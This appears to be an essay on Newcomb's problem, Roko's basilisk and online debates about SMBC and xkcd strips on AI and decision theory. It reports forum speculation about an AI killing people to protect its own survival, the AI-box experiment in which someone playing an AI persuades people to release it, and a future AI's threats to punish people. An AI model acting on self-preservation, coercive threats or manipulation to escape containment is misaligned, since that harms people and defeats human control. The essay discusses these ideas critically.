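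Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time, whichever choice the player makes. Taking one box is then worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000 on average, and taking both is worth 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000. Taking one box has the higher average whenever the predictor's accuracy exceeds 50.05%.

People who take both boxes reply that the predictor has already filled the opaque box or left it empty, and nothing the player does now can change that. Taking both boxes yields $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000 if the million is there, and $1,000 instead of nothing if it isn't, so the second box adds $1,000 either way. The averages above use the probability of finding the million given each choice, as evidential decision theory does, while this reply is based only on what the choice causes.

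Aaronson shows in *Dude, it's like you read my mind* that tossing a coin doesn't get round the problem. If the player takes one box with probability *p* and the predictor fills it with the same probability, the average payoff is $1,000,000*p* + $1,000(1 − *p*). This is $500,500 for a fair coin and is highest when the player is certain to take one box.

Newcomb's problem also helps explain the basilisk, with the future AI as the player and the human as the predictor. By the time the AI acts, people have already helped or not, according to what they expected it to do. Sparing them saves the AI the effort of punishing them whatever they did, just as taking the second box adds $1,000 whatever is in the first. Carrying out the threat is like taking only the first box. But humans are poor predictors of the AI. If their forecasts bear no relation to what it actually does, it gains nothing by punishing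 anyone, even if it reasons acausally.

### The laptop strip of January 2014

An SMBC strip of 19 January 2014 started an argument about whether a choice that is fixed in advance can still matter. The biologist Jerry Coyne discussed it the next day in *A FreeWilly cartoon*, a post on his blog Why Evolution Is True. Judging from his remarks and his readers' comments, the strip seems to show someone who finds a laptop and gets advice from an angel and a devil. A pyramid representing "pure reason" then joins them and argues that the finder and the decision are insignificant on the scale of the universe.

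Coyne took the strip to be about free will and thought it got the subject wrong. As a determinist, he believes that earlier causes, including those inside the finder's body, fix what the finder will do. But he objected to the pyramid's claim that the choice makes no difference. A determined choice still affects whether the owner gets the laptop back.

The distinction is right, but the strip probably does not confuse the two ideas. Several of Coyne's readers thought the pyramid was preaching nihilism, the view that nothing ultimately matters. If they were right, the pyramid can accept that returning the laptop changes what happens to the owner and deny only that this matters. One reader accused Coyne himself of fatalism for writing that the finder's innards had "already" made the decision, because the finder's brain, the reader argued, had not finished working it out.

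In Newcomb's problem, a player who made the same mistake, deciding that deliberating is pointless and picking at random, could lose a lot of money. The predictor's accuracy is evidence that something about the player, such as character or habits of reasoning, largely settles the choice beforehand. But the player's way of deliberating is part of what the predictor forecasts, so someone whose reasoning reliably leads to one box will usually find a million dollars in it.

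People who take both boxes are not fatalists either. They say that the contents of the opaque box are fixed but that the player's winnings still depend on the choice, and they take the second box because doing so causes a gain of $1,000. Both sides think that the choice makes a difference. Taking only the opaque box is a sign that it contains the million, and the two sides disagree about whether that is a reason to do it.

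The reader who accused Coyne of fatalism also asked where we would be if we could not trust people by their known character. Predicting that an honest person will return a laptop does not make the decision any less theirs. Weinersmith could turn the strip into a Newcomb joke just by having the owner leave a reward inside the laptop if they had predicted that the finder would return it.

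## How LessWrong and Reddit readers responded

SMBC's website had no comment section until March 2023, according to SMBC Wiki, so many readers argued about older strips elsewhere, as Coyne's readers did. On LessWrong, they usually argued under a link post, a short post linking to another site. A few commenters can't represent the whole forum, and some of them enjoyed a strip while rejecting its argument.

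### The singularity strip of 2010

The earliest of these posts, dclayh's *Comic about the Singularity*, is probably from January 2010. The singularity is a hypothetical point at which machines smarter than humans transform the world. dclayh linked to that day's SMBC strip and called it very funny, but added that Weinersmith clearly hadn't read "the proper Eliezer essay(s) on post-Singularity life". dclayh probably meant Yudkowsky's essays on "fun theory", which are about what would keep life worth living once technology had removed most hardship.

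The date is uncertain. A LessWrong comment of 18 January 2010 links to the post, but the commenter could have added the link later. The strip's content is unknown because neither dclayh nor anyone else in the thread described it.

Several of the 12 comments on *Comic about the Singularity* were about whether a comic deserved its own post. One person wanted such links kept to the Open Thread, a shared page for short items. Another replied that they would probably have missed it there, and a third welcomed a break from several days of heavy posts. Only one commenter judged the strip's ideas, calling it "quite (half unintentionally) insightful" without saying what the insight was. The other comments were mostly praise for SMBC and discussion of other webcomics, such as *Dresden Codak*.

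### A reader's list of strips

In October 2010, *The Singularity in the Zeitgeist* invited LessWrong users to collect references to the singularity in popular culture. Most of the replies concern television, books and other comics. But one comment, first posted on 1 November 2010, lists more than 50 SMBC strips by number, with a few words about each.

The webcomic is almost certainly SMBC. The comment links to dclayh's thread and to another one about an SMBC strip, and the strip numbers it lists are consistent with its date. Strip 2535 appeared on 29 February 2012. Counting back at one strip a day, the first on the list, number 2041, would have appeared on 23 October 2010, nine days before the comment. The commenter then kept adding new strips to the list for about a year.

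Five of the entries bear on simulation or decision theory. The dates here are estimates from the same count.

| Strip | Approximate date | What the LessWrong reader saw in it |
|---|---|---|
| 83 | 2005 or earlier | timeless decision theory and confusion about free will |
| 2123 | 13 January 2011 | a connection with timeless reasoning |
| 2124 | 14 January 2011 | a malicious simulator who causes a disastrous singularity and frames humanity |
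| 2203 | 3 April 2011 | "yet another(?) simulation scenario" |
| 2401 | 18 October 2011 | a paradox of causal decision theory |

Strip 2401 is the best lead to an SMBC strip about Newcomb's problem, the best-known case where causal decision theory seems to result in bad choices. There are other such cases, including the one where two copies each keep $10 and miss out on $100, so the description isn't enough to tell which paradox Weinersmith used.

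Weinersmith drew strip 83 years before LessWrong opened in 2009, so it can hardly be a joke about Yudkowsky's theory. The reader who listed it presumably recognised a puzzle that the theory addresses. The other entries, including those on timeless reasoning and the malicious simulator, may also reflect the reader's interests more than Weinersmith's.

The list includes criticism as well as praise. Like Coyne, its writer thought SMBC was muddled about free will, and complained that strips 2175 and 2211 present the standard confusions uncritically. The writer also said that strip 1828 appeared to get quantum entanglement "badly wrong".

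Another LessWrong post, "Cartoon which I think will appeal to LW", dates from November 2010, but the cartoon may not be from SMBC. A comment under the post links to dclayh's thread, though that link would suit any cartoon about the singularity.

### Disagreement over strip 2124

The list mentions a LessWrong thread about strip 2124. The thread is almost certainly *Image*, whose full title describes the strip as another "uninformed perspective on risks from AI". Comments linking to that thread are dated 15 and 16 January 2011, one or two days after the strip's estimated date.

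Readers disagreed about what the strip meant. The person who posted it saw an outsider who knew that AI might be dangerous but didn't take the danger seriously. A commenter took it for a parody of science-fiction stories about AI rebellion, and added that Zach Weiner, as Weinersmith was then called, was "a very smart guy" who would have no trouble with the real issues. Someone else thought it showed how expecting AIs to be hostile makes them hostile. The writer of the list saw a simulator framing humanity. Only this last reading would connect the strip with the simulation hypothesis, though not with Bostrom's reasoning about how many people are simulated.

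Readers may have disagreed partly because they saw different versions of the strip. The post linked to a blog's copy, which left out the bonus panel, and a commenter supplied the original.

Readers argued briefly over whether people's fear could create a hostile AI. One who thought it could compared AIs to dogs, which people treat badly when they expect them to be dangerous. This reader argued that an AI that valued its own survival above human life might likewise destroy people it expected to attack it. Others replied that a friendly AI should stay friendly whatever most people expected of it. If an AI would kill to protect itself, they said, its designers had already failed, and it would probably wipe people out once it was strong enough, whether or not they threatened it.

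Most of the thread was about whether building a powerful AI normally produces a dangerous one, a question the strip had prompted. The original poster said it does, an idea LessWrong users often support by pointing out that very few of all possible minds would share human values. A critic answered that most possible computer programs crash or run forever, yet the programs people use mostly work. Engineers don't pick programs at random, and they test them. Another commenter, SarahC, added that human designers would probably build minds somewhat like their own.

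One commenter replied to SarahC that many people can draw a recognisable face but few can capture human values in any form. Someone offered car airbags as an artefact that does contain a human value, the wish not to die in a crash. The first commenter accepted this for isolated values but doubted that it extended to human values as a whole. SarahC was also told that testing a powerful AI is much harder than testing ordinary software, because the AI would have to be safely contained and still interact with people enough to show whether it was friendly.

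At least one reader treated the comic as an argument. A commenter said a highly intelligent friend had shared it on Facebook as "Reason #217 why the singularity isn't that big of a thing". The commenter asked for a concise correction, and someone suggested "Webcomics aren't real".

### Later link posts

By the end of 2011 some users were tired of these links. In *[LINK] SMBC on Confirmation Bias*, from late November, one objected that the forum didn't need a post every time a webcomic mentioned something relevant. Another replied that SMBC often expressed LessWrong's ideas more clearly, briefly and humorously than Yudkowsky did. This is the strongest endorsement of the comic in any of these threads, but it came from one person, under a strip about confirmation bias. Much of the remaining discussion was about whether spoilers ruin stories, because the person who posted the link had wondered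 if naming the strip's subject would ruin the joke.

Strip 2460, "A Short History of Tool Use", came out about three weeks later. *[link] SMBC discusses the Singularity* includes a description of every panel. A human uses a wrench on a rock, then a chain of wrenches on a tower, and then the chain on their own head. In the last panel, the human is gone and the chain forms a loop. The loop apparently stands for tools that improve themselves, which is how many people expect a singularity to begin. In the bonus panel, Weinersmith places Reddit "somewhere between 2 and 3", or between building the tower and working on one's own head.

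A commenter said this didn't amount to discussing the singularity, and doubted that anyone who didn't already know about self-improving AI would understand the strip. This is fair, since the strip gives no reason to expect the loop, and a reader can find it funny without forming a view on whether it will happen. Another commenter was glad that people were downvoting such posts, to discourage users from sharing links just for points. LessWrong also had a link post on strip 2393, *[link] SMBC on utilitarianism and vegatarianism*.

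The strip that came closest to testing a theory was about Felix, a utility monster, which is a being that gets so much more happiness out of resources than anyone else that maximising happiness means giving it nearly everything. The post about the strip, *SMBC comic poorly programmed average utility maximizing AI*, consisted of "I laughed" and a link. One commenter summarised the strip as humanity being enslaved to build pyramids for Felix, whose enjoyment outweighs the misery of billions.

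Another commenter worked out that the result depends on whether the AI maximises average or total happiness. Suppose nine people have a happiness of 10 each and Felix has 1,000, so the average is 109. An AI that maximises the average would kill the other nine, which raises it to 1,000. One that maximises the total would lose 90 by killing them, but would gain 1,000 from every copy of Felix it could make.

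Someone compared Felix with an older LessWrong puzzle, which asks whether it is worse for one person to suffer 50 years of torture or for an enormous number of people to suffer a slight discomfort. If adding up the small harms justifies the torture, the commenter asked, why doesn't adding up Felix's joy justify the pyramids? Someone replied that Felix's case creates a bad incentive, since anyone able to become a utility monster would gain by doing so. The strip is not about Pascal's mugging, because nothing about Felix's happiness is improbable, but this objection resembles the complaint that Pascal's mugger can control people by naming a bigger number.

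A LessWrong user reposted another strip, "Align", about AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. In the hovertext, someone says we have to create "new bigotries faster than they can learn to live in harmony". "They" are presumably AIs, so human safety would depend on teaching machines to hate each other. The user linked to Weinersmith's Patreon page and recommended following him for his occasional comics about AI. The strip is not about the simulation argument, Roko's basilisk, Pascal's mugging or Newcomb's problem.

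### Reddit and the xkcd comparison

No Reddit threads about these SMBC strips have been found, whether on the comic's own forum, on r/slatestarcodex (where people discuss the rationalist community) or on r/SneerClub (where people mock it). Reddit is large and hard to search, so such threads may well exist. Reddit was part of the response to a strip from another webcomic, xkcd, which joked explicitly about the basilisk on 21 November 2014.

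The xkcd strip is about Yudkowsky's AI-box experiment, in which he played an AI confined to a computer and persuaded some volunteers to let him out, even though they had bet money that they wouldn't. According to the transcript at explain xkcd, a man opens a box marked "Superintelligent AI", and the AI, which likes the box, frightens him into putting it back. In the hovertext, the speaker is working on an AI that will forever torment everyone who failed to make fun of "the Roko's Basilisk people". This AI makes the opposite demand to the one Roko imagined, and the possibility of such a rival is a standard objection to his argument.

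The LessWrong thread *xkcd on the AI box experiment* drew 234 comments, compared with 12 for dclayh's post. Some were about the strip itself. One regular xkcd reader was annoyed that many people would first hear of the AI-box experiment alongside a far more speculative idea that they were invited to mock. Others disagreed about whether the strip was funny. Yudkowsky took up the strip's premise and remarked that an AI that would manipulate the outside world to stay in its box was not a good design. Another user imagined the AI destroying all life so that nobody could open the box again.

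Much of the discussion was about Yudkowsky's conduct. Several commenters blamed his ban on the topic, still in force after more than four years, for making the basilisk famous. One thought that perhaps a hundred more people had heard of the idea because of his reaction. Another was grateful for the affair because it had stopped them from idolising him.

Yudkowsky had also answered the strip on Reddit's xkcd forum. According to commenters, the moderators removed his reply as antagonistic and objected that he had brought a "personal vendetta" against RationalWiki into a discussion of a comic that never mentioned the site. The moderators later restored an edited version. On LessWrong, one user argued that Yudkowsky had no standing to complain that people learned about the basilisk from RationalWiki, since he had prevented them from learning about it on LessWrong.

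Former members of a LessWrong Facebook group complained that Yudkowsky had expelled them without warning after they discussed an article about the basilisk. He replied that he had been removing everyone who made stupid comments, and that people mocking the basilisk were a legitimate target. One user told him that unexplained bans make enemies, and another suspected that the deletions could leave a worse impression than the comments.

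Readers had plenty of advice on what Yudkowsky should do instead. One popular idea was to sell plush basilisks to raise money for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which he co-founded. One commenter told him to make fun of himself, as long as he was funnier than xkcd or SMBC could be. Others wanted a calm, factual page on LessWrong, since searches led people to RationalWiki first. LessWrong now has one, *Roko's basilisk*, which records that the forum's users broadly rejected the argument.

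The thread included a short exchange about the argument itself. TobyBartels recommended never giving in to blackmail. Jiro asked what would happen if the AI committed itself to punishing people anyway. wedrifid objected that other people's behaviour could make it useful to hurt someone who would never give in.

wedrifid's objection holds under certain conditions. In the earlier example, the AI gained 19.3 on average from threatening a person who might respond, and lost 0.9 on one who never would. If half the population ignores threats and the AI threatens everyone, it still gains 9.2 per person. Refusing protects someone only if the AI can tell who the refusers are and can spare them without making its threat less frightening to everyone else.
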